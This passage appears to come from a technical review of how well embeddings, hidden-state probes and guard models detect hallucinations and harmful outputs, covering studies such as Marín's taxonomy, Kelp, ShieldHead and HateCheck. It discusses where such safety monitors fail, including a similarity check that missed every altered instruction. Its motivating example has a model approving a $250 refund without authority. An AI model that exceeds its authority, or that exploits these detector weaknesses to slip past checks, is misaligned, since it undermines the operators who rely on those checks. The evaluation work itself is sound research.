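Adeola (2026), in *Focus On Facts*, measured how strongly wording can outweigh facts in embedding similarity. For each of 8,327 test passages, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed (in one, a magnesium surface became a beryllium surface) and a longer rewrite that kept all the facts. An encoder with 80 million parameters gave the near-copies an average similarity of 0.992 to the originals, compared with 0.827 for the faithful rewrites. It ranked the near-copy above the rewrite in 99.6% of cases.

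Length explains some of this, since the rewrites averaged 574 words across the whole dataset and the originals only 116. But in the quarter of cases where the rewrites had grown least, the near-copies still scored 0.12 higher on average. After Adeola retrained the encoder with near-copies as hard negatives, it ranked the faithful rewrite first in 29.4% of cases, up from 0.4%, but it still usually ranked the near-copy first.

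Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, explains why such tests can make encoders look worse than they are. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, while a paraphrase replaces most of the words, so a test with natural examples mixes the effects of meaning and wording. Frias built a small set of pairs that varied them separately. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the two best of nine encoder configurations separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90. Each of these comparisons had only 10 reversals and 10 paraphrases, so the exact figures are uncertain.

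The encoder in a production system that Frias audited scored close to chance on the same set. The system's check, meant to detect rewrites that changed an instruction, missed all 56 altered instructions. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug", and the two had a similarity of 0.96. Both results can be true because a system processes natural text, in which wording and meaning are not kept separate.

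The embedding of a short text retains most of its wording. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained a model to reconstruct texts of 60 to 80 characters from their embeddings alone. With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, the model recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones exactly, apart from capital letters and spacing. They also cite earlier work by Morris and colleagues that recovered 92% of 32-token texts. An embedding of a short answer therefore probably records whether the answer was "Canberra" or "Sydney", although a single vector for a long document must leave out more.

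A simple head may not be able to use that record. Two vectors of length 1 are √(2 − 2cos) apart, where cos is their cosine similarity, so a typical near-copy in Adeola's test was about 0.13 from its original. In logistic regression, the sum w·z + b can differ between two texts by at most the length of w times the distance between their embeddings. Raising the probability from 0.12 to 0.88 means raising the sum from −2 to 2, so at a distance of 0.13, w must have a length of at least 31. A head can have weights that large, but they also magnify irrelevant differences between texts, and the penalties developers use to limit memorisation shrink them.

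Logistic regression can also fail to separate true sentences from false ones when their embeddings are far apart. Canberra is the capital of Australia, and Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. Swapping the cities makes both sentences false. Suppose an encoder simply added one vector for the sentence frame and one for the city. The embeddings of the two true sentences would then have the same sum as those of the two false ones, so the two pairs would have equal total scores under logistic regression. No choice of w and b could put both true sentences on one side of the boundary and both false ones on the other. Real encoders do more than add, and a nonlinear head could separate these four sentences. To judge new sentences, though, it would need either an embedding that already reflects whether the city fits the frame or enough labels to learn each fact separately.

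### When the label depends on another text

The embedding of a response sometimes can't show whether the response is faithful to its source. Suppose a model tells a customer, "The warranty lasts two years." This is faithful to a manual that gives two years and unfaithful to one that gives three. A detector that receives only the response gets the same embedding in both cases and must return the same verdict, so it is wrong in one of them. A better encoder or more training data can't change this. If a fraction p of the occurrences of a response are unfaithful, any fixed verdict on that response is wrong for at least a fraction min(p, 1 − p) of them.

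The argument holds for faithfulness errors by definition. Still, a detector given only the response can score above chance on average, because some kinds of response are more often unfaithful than others. In RAGTruth, business descriptions contain hallucinations more than twice as often as answers to questions. On a test set with equal numbers of these two response types, a detector that recognised only the type of task would have an AUROC of about 0.70.

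Supplying the source removes the logical obstacle, but how the developer supplies it matters. If the encoder processes the source and response separately, the source's vector has to preserve every detail that a response might get wrong. A network that processes both together, like the observer in Rathmayr and colleagues' experiments, can compare each claim with the relevant passage.

The missing text can also be the user's request. Alansari and Luqman count a full paragraph as a faithfulness error if the user asked for a one-sentence summary. The paragraph may be accurate, and nothing in it shows that the user wanted something shorter.

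The same applies to some harmful content. "Yes, you can mix them" is harmless if the user asked about two colours of paint and dangerous if the user asked about bleach and ammonia, which produce toxic gas. A detector can tell these apart only if it also receives the request, either embedded with the reply or as a second vector. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful whatever the user asked, so the response alone may be enough. Response-only detectors are therefore most limited where replies are short and depend heavily on the question.

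Toxicity should be easier to detect than hallucination, because insults, slurs and threats often show in the words themselves. Embeddings also capture style, not just subject. Adeola compared embeddings of the same content written in different styles and found an average similarity of 0.79, so changing the style moved the vector noticeably. Retraining the encoder to focus on facts raised the similarity to 0.96. Such an encoder might be worse at detecting toxicity, since it would partly ignore the difference between a polite remark and a rude one.

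The wording of an output doesn't always show whether it is toxic. A model that translates an abusive message for its recipient has to repeat the abuse, and a polite sentence can be a threat to someone who knows the background.

### Marín's three types of hallucination

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, turned the argument about training into predictions about which hallucinations embeddings can reveal. Marín distinguishes three types:

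- *Unfaithfulness*: the model ignores the source it was given, and its answer stays close to the question.
- *Confabulation*: the model invents something foreign to the subject, for example that FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control".
- *Factual error*: the model gets a detail wrong in an otherwise suitable answer, such as the amount of deposits that the agency insures.

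Marín uses "factual error" more narrowly than most researchers do, because the term excludes confabulations, which are also false about the world. "Wrong-detail error" is a clearer name for what Marín means. Marín predicts that embeddings can reveal unfaithfulness and confabulation but not wrong-detail errors, because an answer with one wrong detail lies in the same region of embedding space as a correct answer.

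For unfaithfulness, Marín (2025), in *Semantic Grounding Index*, had already proposed a measure that compares two angles:

SGI = θ(r, q) / θ(r, c), where θ(a, b) = arccos(f(a)·f(b))

Here q is the question, c the source and r the response. A value above 1 means the response is closer to the source than to the question, which Marín takes as a sign that the model used the source.

The triangle inequality limits how informative this ratio can be, because it confines the ratio to between |θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) − 1| and θ(q, c)/θ(r, c) + 1. If the response is 1.0 radian from the source and the question is only 0.3 from it, the ratio must be between 0.7 and 1.3. If the question is 1.2 from the source, the range widens to between 0.2 and 2.2. The ratio should therefore work better when the question and source are further apart. In 5,000 examples from HaluEval's question-answering part, AUROC rose from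 0.721 in the third with the smallest angles between question and source to 0.832 in the third with the largest.

The directional index works without a source. It looks at the direction from the question's embedding to the response's:

δ(q, r) = (f(r) − f(q)) / ‖f(r) − f(q)‖

Γ(q, r) = δ(q, r)·μ

The developer computes μ by averaging δ over many correct question-answer pairs and rescaling the result to length 1. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a low value means the response departs from its question in an unusual direction. A version designed for varied subjects computes μ from the reference questions most similar to the new one. The method needs examples of correct answers but no labelled hallucinations. It assumes that correct answers lie in a consistent direction from their questions and that false ones don't.

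### How the predictions fared

On HaluEval, the Semantic Grounding Index had an average AUROC of about 0.81 across five encoders, but plain cosine similarity with one encoder did better, at 0.941. Marín argues that the index shows whether a response drew on the source, which a single similarity score doesn't.

Marín then tested whether results on HaluEval hold for other false answers. One person wrote confabulations for 212 questions in nine fields, including medicine, law, finance and programming. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote another set of false answers to the same questions. For each pair of a correct and a false answer, Marín counted a success if the correct answer was more similar to the question. Guessing would succeed half the time.

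| Encoder | Human-written false answers | Claude's false answers | HaluEval (500 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 69.3% | 72.6% | 95.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 78.3% | 75.9% | 97.2% |
| bge-small | 71.7% | 73.1% | 96.6% |
| gte-small | 69.3% | 73.6% | 88.4% |

The success rate fell from 88–97% on HaluEval to 69–78% on the human-written answers. Even the lower figures would be hard to reach in practice, because an operator usually has only one answer to judge and no correct version to compare it with. A natural language inference (NLI) model, which judges whether one text entails or contradicts another, did worse on the human-written answers, at 57.5%.

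Marín thinks that high scores on HaluEval mostly reflect traces a model leaves when told to write falsehoods. The middle column is evidence against this, because Claude also wrote those false answers on request, and they were about as hard to detect as the human ones. The cause seems more likely to be something specific to HaluEval, such as its questions, its answer format or the older ChatGPT model that wrote its false answers.

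The HaluEval figures also have problems. In the 2025 paper, false answers were closer to the question than correct ones were. The 2026 paper reports the reverse, including for MiniLM and mpnet, which both papers used. The two findings can't both be true of the same answers. The 2026 paper also attributes three Semantic Grounding Index results to MiniLM that the 2025 paper gives as averages over all five encoders. The modest scores on the 212 questions are therefore more informative than the exact size of the drop.

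The success rate was 56.9% in template-like fields, where answers follow fixed forms such as contract clauses or function signatures, and 87.8% in declarative fields, where answers explain how something works. Marín's explanation is that the template dominates the embedding, so one false entry barely changes it, while a false explanation brings in vocabulary from another subject. The percentages match mpnet's overall result exactly if there were 65 template-like pairs and 147 declarative ones. With 65 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the template-like fields runs from about 45% to 68%, so performance there may be no better than guessing. Six of the nine fields had fewer than 15 pairs, too few to say much about any one of them.

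By contrast, an earlier version of the study, from January 2026, reports an AUROC of 0.96 for the directional index on 142 human-written confabulations in finance, medicine and law, with a drop of only 3.8% across fields. On standard benchmarks, the index scored 0.76 to 0.99 within a field and 0.50 across fields. The later test used plain cosine similarity, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. In the January confabulation test, a language model wrote the correct answers and a person wrote the false ones, so the index may have partly measured the difference between their writing styles.

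Results on other researchers' data were mixed. On 900 expert-checked claims, the NLI model's AUROC was 0.452, which is below chance, and the directional index's was about 0.24 higher. On 102 sentences from WikiBio GPT-3, the directional index's AUROC was 0.13 lower than the NLI model's. Marín attributes the second result to WikiBio's mix of confabulations and wrong-detail errors. That may be true, but the test would be more convincing if someone had sorted the errors into types before seeing the scores.

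Marín tested wrong-detail errors separately on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, each with a truthful and a false answer. Cosine similarity to the question had an AUROC of 0.365, and the NLI model had 0.311. Both are below 0.5 because these methods tended to rate the false answers above the truthful ones. The directional index scored 0.535 when Marín kept the test answers out of the reference set, which is indistinguishable from guessing. These results so far fit the prediction.

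Logistic regression on the embeddings, however, reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to writing style, since the truthful answers are longer and more cautious while the false ones are short and blunt. The explanation is plausible because such shortcuts are common in hallucination benchmarks. It would still need a test on answers of equal length and caution, since the theory is hard to refute if every success can be attributed to style.

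### Limits of the argument

The evidence does not support a claim as strong as Marín's, that a hallucination resembling well-grounded text is invisible "by construction" to contrastively trained encoders. Marín acknowledges that nobody has proved that true and false answers are inseparable for every such encoder. Wang and Isola's theorem gives some reason to doubt the claim, since an encoder that spreads its vectors evenly over the sphere preserves information about how texts differ. The human-written confabulations all came from one English speaker without expertise in the fields, so they may reflect that person's habits.

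The argument is also mainly about angles between separately encoded texts, and a trained head can use more than angles. Adeola trained logistic regression to predict whether one short sentence entailed or contradicted another, using their embeddings and the absolute differences between them. It was right 87% of the time, or 71% when some pairs were neither, with the same encoder whose cosine similarity almost always preferred the altered near-copy. Some of the 87% may come from words typical of contradictions, but the result shows that poor results from cosine similarity don't rule out a useful classifier. After Adeola retrained the encoder, accuracy on this task fell from 87% to 70%, so an encoder that is better at matching facts can be worse for another kind of check.

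Hidden states fall outside the argument more clearly, because language models learn to predict the next token instead of matching pairs of texts. Marín also claims more broadly that embeddings capture which words occur together, not what is true. But Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that learning from co-occurrence can itself produce a signal of truth. They trained small models on sequences of two statements that were either both true or both random. A model that recognises the first statement as false can predict the second better, so representing truth internally improves its predictions. In their simplified case with many possible answers, the improvement is largest, at one bit per prediction, when half the sequences are true.

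Their analysis also shows how the signal arises. The model retrieves the answer it predicts and combines it with the answer in the text. When the two match, parts of the vector cancel and it becomes shorter. A normalisation step then turns this difference in length into a difference in direction, which a flat boundary can detect. The vector therefore encodes whether the sentence frame and city fit together, which a simple sum of the two does not. Learning to encode this could help a model predict real text. In a collection of annotated news articles, two event mentions from the same article were both definitely false about twice as often as chance would predict, although such pairs were very rare.

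In this theory, "true" means whatever the training data most often gives as the answer, so a popular misconception could count as true. The model must also have learned the relevant fact. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) looks for a truth signal in hidden states using pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". Its main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, correctly completed only 64 of 200 facts from one dataset. For the others, the model may have no stored answer for a probe to compare the statement with.

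## Benchmark experiments on toxic and harmful content

In published tests, small detectors find most harmful content. Some match guard models (language models fine-tuned to classify unsafe text) that are a hundred times larger. But nearly all of these tests use data similar to the detector's training data, and some datasets contain patterns that make the task easier than it would be in practice.

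### An early detector for prompts

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails Using Fine-tuned BERT Embeddings*, Zheng, Rana and Stolcke (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small general-purpose language model, on AEGIS, the predecessor of Aegis 2.0. They trained it on groups of three texts, two from the same category (such as illegal weapons) and one from another. Training moved the embeddings of the first two closer together and the third further away. A small neural network then classified the embeddings. The whole detector has 67 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for Llama Guard.

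The detector is for user prompts. Zheng and colleagues note that the same method could check outputs, but they did not test this.

On 1,037 test texts, the detector had an accuracy of 88.8% and an F1 of 0.89. This F1 matches that of the best guard models in the comparison and is far above those of the original Llama Guard (0.62) and OpenAI's moderation service (0.34). However, Zheng and colleagues took the other models' scores from earlier work on AEGIS instead of rerunning the models. They also removed every ambiguous text that annotators had marked "Needs Caution", whereas the earlier work counted these as unsafe, so their detector had an easier test.

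The gap also depends heavily on the metric. On the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, the detector scored 0.946, Llama Guard 0.930 and OpenAI's service 0.895, so all three ranked the texts about equally well. Llama Guard and OpenAI's service had low F1 scores mostly because their thresholds didn't suit AEGIS's labels, which an operator could fix with a modest number of labelled examples.

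The test set may also have leaked into fine-tuning. Zheng and colleagues list 8,637 training texts and 1,037 test texts but report 9,674 fine-tuning samples, which is exactly the sum of the two. This may be an error in the write-up. If it isn't, the encoder was fine-tuned on the test texts and their labels, and the 0.89 is too high.

Their speed comparison is hard to believe. They report 0.05 seconds for their detector and over 140 seconds for a fine-tuned Llama Guard on one GPU. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025) measured 1.0 to 1.5 seconds for a Llama Guard model in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*. They work for a company that sells guardrails, but their figure is much closer to other measurements. In their tests, the smallest classifiers took 0.04 to 0.08 seconds. General-purpose language models prompted as judges took 0.4 to almost 9 seconds, and those told to reason step by step were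 the slowest.

### Comparing two predictors

Most detectors reduce a text to one vector before classifying it. Akrout and colleagues instead look at how the embedding changes from one token to the next. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model computes a vector for every token in a response. The method adds extra numbers calculated from each vector, which lets a linear rule capture some nonlinear patterns. The extended vector for token k is zₖ.
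2. Using only safe responses, the method finds the matrix A that best predicts each vector from the one before it, so that zₖ₊₁ ≈ A zₖ. It does this by least squares, which minimises the total squared error.
3. It fits a second matrix in the same way, using only unsafe responses.
4. For a new response, both matrices predict every next token's embedding. The method measures how far each prediction is from the actual embedding and compares the total errors.

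The score is:

Score = √(Σ eᵤ²) − √(Σ eₛ²)

Here eᵤ is the error of the "unsafe" matrix at one token, eₛ is the error of the "safe" matrix, and the sums run over all tokens. If the total errors are 9.2 for the unsafe matrix and 10.0 for the safe one, the score is −0.8. A negative score means the response moves through embedding space more like the unsafe examples, and the detector flags scores below a chosen threshold. To account for the user's request, Akrout and colleagues fit two more matrices on safe and unsafe prompts and add the prompt's squared errors to the sums.

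The paper describes the method as needing "no task-specific training". This is misleading, because someone has to label the examples as safe or unsafe before the method can fit the matrices, and choosing the threshold with the best F1 also requires labels. The method also fits far more parameters than an ordinary classifier head. With embeddings of 4,096 numbers, logistic regression has 4,097 parameters, while a full matrix has nearly 17 million entries, even without the extra numbers from step 1. The method avoids fine-tuning the embedding model, but so does logistic regression. The results tables don't include a plain classifier head on the same embeddings, so they don't show whether following the sequence of tokens helps.

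On Aegis 2.0, the best F1 on responses of all lengths was 72.9 without the prompt and 73.8 with it. The headline F1 of 77.0 covers only texts of at least 150 tokens, on which the same embedding model scored 72.8 without the prompt. Akrout and colleagues compare this result with a guard model that Nvidia fine-tuned on the dataset. They report that model's F1 as 80.8 in one place and 86.8 in another, both higher than their own detector's.

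Adding the prompt helps less than the motivating example suggests. In that example, a customer asks about a missing parcel and the model approves a $250 refund without authority. The request and the reply both look harmless, and only the combination is a problem. But with a threshold of zero, the method amounts to adding a score for the prompt to a score for the response. If both look harmless, it classifies the pair as harmless, unless the embedding model processes the response together with the prompt. The method is better suited to cases where both the request and the answer look suspicious.

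The results on BeaverTails look better, with an F1 of 80.0 at all lengths and up to 86.7 for texts of at least 150 tokens, compared with 87.3 for the BeaverTails researchers' own moderation model. But a high F1 is easy to get when most texts are unsafe. A detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the share of unsafe texts, π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). About 55% of BeaverTails labels are "unsafe", so flagging everything would give an F1 of 71. The published accuracy and recall imply that about 67% of the longer texts are unsafe, which would raise that F1 to about 81. Much of the rise from 80.0 to 86.7 therefore comes from the higher share of unsafe texts. Accuracy rose only three points, from 78.4% to 81.4%.

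In a test where the detector saw only the prompts, its F1 at all lengths was 73.1, barely above the 71 that the same calculation gives for flagging everything.

### Scoring each token during generation

Chatbots usually show their answers word by word, so a detector that waits for the full answer either delays it or lets users read harmful text first. Running an ordinary detector on the unfinished text after every token causes many false alarms, because each check is another chance to make a mistake. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless tokens and its errors were independent, it would stop 39% of harmless 500-token answers.

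In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, to classify complete responses as harmful or harmless. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 92.8. When they ran the same classifier on every partial response, macro F1 fell to 78.6. The classifier still caught 98% of harmful responses, but about a third of its alarms were false.

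The Streaming Content Monitor is a separate Qwen2.5 model that reads the prompt, and the answer as the generator produces it. It stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens, between 1 and 10. Like an observer, it works with closed generators, but the operator has to fine-tune and run a second language model with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Training the monitor requires a label for every token, and hand-labelling millions of tokens would be very expensive. Li, Sheng and colleagues instead had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences as harmful. This rule is crude, since it would mark "kitchen" as harmful in a sentence about making a bomb in a kitchen. The monitor still did well on their test set, with a macro F1 of 95.6 to 97.9 depending on its size, and it needed on average only the first 18% of an answer. ModernBERT,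 a 0.4-billion-parameter text encoder that they fine-tuned to read whole answers, scored 96.4.

Their dataset explains part of this success:

- Nearly 99% of the harmful responses answer a harmful prompt, compared with 37% of the harmless ones. Flagging every answer to a harmful prompt would already give a macro F1 of about 78.
- Before filtering, about 41% of the harmful responses came from an "uncensored" version of Llama 3.1, which supplied none of the harmless ones. A detector could learn to recognise that model's style.
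- Harmful responses average 416 words and harmless ones 216.

The first pattern also makes early detection less surprising. When the prompt is harmful, the opening words of the response often show whether the model is refusing or complying, so the monitor may be detecting compliance more than harm. Harmful questions are also much more common in this dataset than in real use.

In *ShieldHead*, Xuan, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a small neural network on the generator's last layer of hidden states. They had labels only for whole prompts and responses, so they began by giving every token the label of its text. During training, they kept a typical vector for "safe" and another for "unsafe", built from the tokens that the network was surest about, and gradually moved each token's label towards that of the nearer vector. A word like "the" in an unsafe answer can therefore lose its "unsafe"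 label.

ShieldHead adds 0.4 milliseconds to the 48 milliseconds that an 8-billion-parameter model takes to generate each token. Its token-level accuracy is much less certain. Xuan and colleagues tested it on only 30 hand-labelled conversations, where it had an F1 of 84.7 and an accuracy of 78.0%. About 65% of the tokens in these conversations were labelled unsafe, partly because annotators gave that label to everything in a sentence after the first unsafe token. At that rate, a detector that flagged every token would have an F1 of about 79.

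To test detection on whole responses, Xuan and colleagues used two public test sets of responses that other models had written earlier. The generator only read these responses, so the experiment tested it as an observer. In *Kelp*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) object to this kind of test because a deployed probe has to judge the generator's own answers. They collected new answers from ten open models and had the language model Kimi-K2 label most of them.

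Kelp, a probe with 20 million parameters, updates a running memory after each token, so evidence of harm can build up over an answer. It learns from whole-response labels, with training rules that suit a system that stops at the first alarm. Training treats the first ten tokens of every answer as harmless and gives the last ten the label of the whole answer. In between, it penalises sudden changes and any fall in the harm score.

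On answers from Qwen3-8B, where one flagged token was enough to reject the whole answer, the F1 scores were:

| Detector | WildGuard prompts | S-Eval prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 0.833 | 0.925 |
| RoBERTa, a fine-tuned text encoder | 0.766 | 0.876 |
| ShieldHead | 0.331 | 0.729 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.560 | 0.455 |

Kelp adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, which is less than half a second for a 1,024-token answer that takes 23 seconds to generate. When refusals replaced the answers Kelp flagged, the share of harmful answers to WildGuard prompts fell from 16.5% to 2.0%. Scores on a general helpfulness test hardly changed (7.74 to 7.66 out of 10), which suggests that Kelp rarely blocks ordinary answers.

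Kelp's lead over the other probes is less convincing. A plain network reading only the last token's hidden state scored 0.241 on complete answers to WildGuard prompts. If 16.5% of those answers were harmful, flagging all of them would score about 0.28. Xuan and colleagues got good results from a similar design, so the baseline may have been poorly trained. The comparison with RoBERTa is more informative, because RoBERTa is a strong alternative that needs little compute and no access to the generator. Kelp beats it by 5 to 7 points. But Kimi-K2 labelled the WildGuard answers in both the training and test data, so any trained detector's score there may partly reflect how well it predicts Kimi-K2's labels. Llama Guard 3 applies its own safety policy and did not have this advantage.

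### Small classifiers and LLM judges

BeaverTails allows a rough comparison, because several research groups have used it:

| Detector | Type | F1 on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | | about 71 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 75.5 |
| Akrout and colleagues, all lengths | Embeddings | 80.0 |
| ShieldHead | Probe | 80.0 |
| WildGuard | Guard model | 84.1 |
| The dataset's own moderation model | Fine-tuned language model | 87.3 |
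| GPT-4 with a few examples | LLM judge | 88.5 |

The scores come from different test samples, so small gaps between them mean little. ShieldHead and WildGuard were also trained on a different dataset, which makes their task harder than the one Akrout and colleagues set. Even so, the best language models scored seven to nine points higher than the two small detectors.

The order changes on Safe-RLHF, the other set of responses that Xuan and colleagues used. ShieldHead scored 88.5 there, WildGuard 84.0 and GPT-4 76.3. The paper gives GPT-4's average over the two sets as 72.4, but its two scores average 82.4, so ShieldHead's average lead is about 2 points instead of 12. ShieldHead's score on Safe-RLHF fell to 76.7 with Llama-3.1-8B as its base model instead of Gemma2-9B, so developers can't assume that a design will work equally well on different generators.

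GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent comparison. Three researchers labelled 112 of 766 Reddit posts about AI as toxic. Eight language models then received the definition of toxicity and rules for borderline cases. For example, criticism of an AI company isn't toxic unless it becomes rude or insulting.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
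|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| GLM-4-32B, the lowest-scoring judge | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| GTR-T5 embeddings | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| MiniLM embeddings | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.25 |

The two embedding methods did about as well as flagging every post, which would give an F1 of 0.26. This is only weak evidence against embedding-based detectors, because neither method had a trained classifier head. Each compared the post's embedding with the embeddings of the two written definitions, "toxic" and "non-toxic", and chose the closer one. The definitions share most of their words and both describe rudeness, so which one a post is closer to has little to do with whether the post is rude. A head trained on a few thousand labelled posts would probably do much better, but the study doesn't include one.

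When no labels are available, a judge can work from a written definition. Given one, GPT-5.4-mini agreed with the final human labels about as well as the annotators had agreed with one another before discussing the posts. Its kappa was 0.72, while theirs was 0.69 on the posts from the more hostile communities. It missed about a fifth of the toxic posts, and about a quarter of the posts it flagged were not toxic. Larger and newer judges may do better. People wrote the posts, and toxic model outputs may look different.

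### Negation, quotation and implicit abuse

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) uses a method from software testing to show what kinds of text a hate speech detector gets wrong, which an overall F1 score doesn't show. It contains 3,728 short test cases, divided into 29 groups that each test one ability. Many cases come in contrasting pairs, such as the hateful "I hate immigrants" and the non-hateful "I love immigrants". A detector that judges both by the word "immigrants" will get one of them wrong. For every case, at least four of five annotators agreed with the label.

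They tested two fine-tuned versions of the text encoder BERT and two commercial services, Google's Perspective and SiftNinja. Five years later, *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) used the same cases on three language models that received only a prompt. The table gives the percentage of cases that each detector classified correctly, converted from error rates for the language models:

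| Type of text | Two BERT models | Perspective | Llama-3 | Mistral | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13, 12 | 4 | 63 | over 76 | 78 |
| Criticism that quotes hate | 27, 33 | 16 | 6 | 23 | 15 |
| Criticism that refers to hate | 29, 30 | 18 | 20 | 58 | 31 |
| Implicit abuse ("[group] belong in a zoo") | 71, 61 | 85 | over 94 | 58 | 71 |

Random guessing would get half of each group right, so the BERT models' 13% accuracy on negated hate means that they consistently classified these sentences as hateful. Their classifications evidently depended on "deserves to die" and not on "No". SiftNinja got 96% of the negated sentences right only because it flagged so little. It missed every case of implicit abuse and at least 90% of cases in most categories of open hate.

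The language models handled negation much better than the older detectors did, but quotation remained a serious problem. Llama-3 flagged 94% of the sentences that quoted a hateful statement to condemn it. A chatbot writes such sentences whenever it explains why a comment is offensive, so a company that checked its chatbot's outputs with a detector like this would block some of the most useful answers on the subject.

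Detectors that rely on offensive words make the opposite error on implicit abuse. They miss sentences like "[Group] belong in a zoo" because these contain no insult or slur. Llama-3 caught nearly all such cases, while Mistral missed 42%. Llama-3 may have scored well simply because it tends to label text hateful, since it also flagged 71% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs.

These results are weak evidence about classifier heads on the newest text encoders, because the BERT models are old and the language models worked from prompts. In Frias's small test, the best encoders could often distinguish a sentence with its meaning reversed from a paraphrase, so a modern embedding may well contain the information needed to recognise negation. But the head won't learn to use that information if nearly every training text that contains "deserves to die" is hateful. An obvious remedy is to add negated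 and quoted examples to the training data. A similar approach, adding harmless sentences about identity groups, reduced bias in earlier toxicity classifiers.

The choice of encoder can make the problem worse. Zheng and colleagues chose one that had not been trained to recognise contradictions, reasoning that two contradictory statements usually belong to the same category of content. That is sensible for sorting prompts by subject, but a toxicity detector needs to separate a hateful statement from a sentence condemning it, even though both share a subject.

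*Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) applies HateCheck to four current language models, asking each for a label, a confidence score and a written reason. It compares the reasons given for sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and concludes that the models don't apply the same concept of hate speech to every group. A classifier head gives no reasons, so a developer can't check it this way, but comparing its scores on such sentences would at least show whether it treats the groups differently.

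## Benchmark experiments on hallucination

Toxicity often shows in an output's wording, but a false sentence can look just like a true one. Most researchers who build embedding-based hallucination detectors therefore classify a language model's hidden states instead of a text encoder's embeddings, hoping that the hidden states indicate whether a statement is true or supported. On data similar to their training data, the better of these detectors reach AUROCs of about 0.85 to 0.9, but part of that performance often comes from recognising hard questions or error-prone generators rather than the errors themselves.

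### True and false statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They reasoned that a language model has to represent whether a statement is true in order to predict what comes next. For example, after "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to call this a misconception. Ravfogel and colleagues later showed how such a representation can arise in small models.

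Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements on six topics. For five of the topics, they filled in templates from tables ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1") and made false versions by inserting a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). For the sixth, ChatGPT wrote scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked. Their detector, SAPLMA, runs each statement through an open language model, takes the last token's hidden state at one layer, and classifies it with a small neural network of three hidden layers. They trained it on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't do well just by memorising facts about cities or animals.

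The table shows accuracy at the best of five layers for each language model, along with the accuracy of the same network trained on BERT embeddings. Half of the statements are true, so guessing would get about 50%.

| Topic | Llama 2-7b | OPT-6.7b | BERT embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 81% | 54% |
| Inventions | 89% | 73% | 55% |
| Companies | 87% | 81% | 55% |
| Scientific facts | 83% | 68% | 53% |
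| Animals | 78% | 61% | 52% |
| Chemical elements | 69% | 62% | 56% |
| Average | 83% | 71% | 54% |

The BERT results fit the theoretical argument that a text encoder's embeddings contain little information about truth. However, BERT is much smaller than the two language models, so it may not have learned most of these facts. Prompting OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples gave an accuracy of only 54%, lower than the probe's accuracy on the same model.

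In *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) trained 100 new probes on the same statements and got almost the same results. But they argue that the statements are too easy, because random swaps produce sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would rarely write. They built a harder set in which the language model assigned each false statement roughly the same probability as the true one. On the five template topics, accuracy with Llama 2-7b fell from 83% to 74%, or to 77% when they also trained the probe on the harder statements. Some of the new test sets are small, and the one about animals has only 116 statements.

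### Answers the model wrote itself

SAPLMA did worse on sentences that a model wrote, which are the ones an operator needs to check. Azaria and Mitchell had OPT-6.7b write 245 factual sentences, which three people checked. The probe's AUROC was 0.76 at the best layer, and its accuracy at the default threshold was 64%. Choosing a threshold on 30% of the sentences raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. GPT-4, when prompted to label the sentences, got 84% right. The human labels were sometimes debatable. All three people marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell note that it is true in winter.

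Servedio and colleagues got even lower scores on trivia questions. They trained and tested SAPLMA's network on the models' own answers, which GPT-4o mini had labelled, and its average accuracy was 56% to 59%, depending on the model and layer.

Their test was unusually strict, though. They asked each question ten times and kept only the questions the model got right about half the time. An ordinary test set also includes questions the model almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong, so a probe can score well by recognising which questions are hard. Their selection removes most of that advantage. The low accuracy suggests that these probes are poor at telling right from wrong answers to the same question. The probes could still help an operator who only wants to know which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

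### Labels from the model's own uncertainty

If a probe mostly detects that a model is unsure, a developer could train it to predict uncertainty directly and avoid the cost of checking answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, did this with semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each question, and a natural language inference model put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, semantic entropy is:

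H = −Σ pₖ log pₖ

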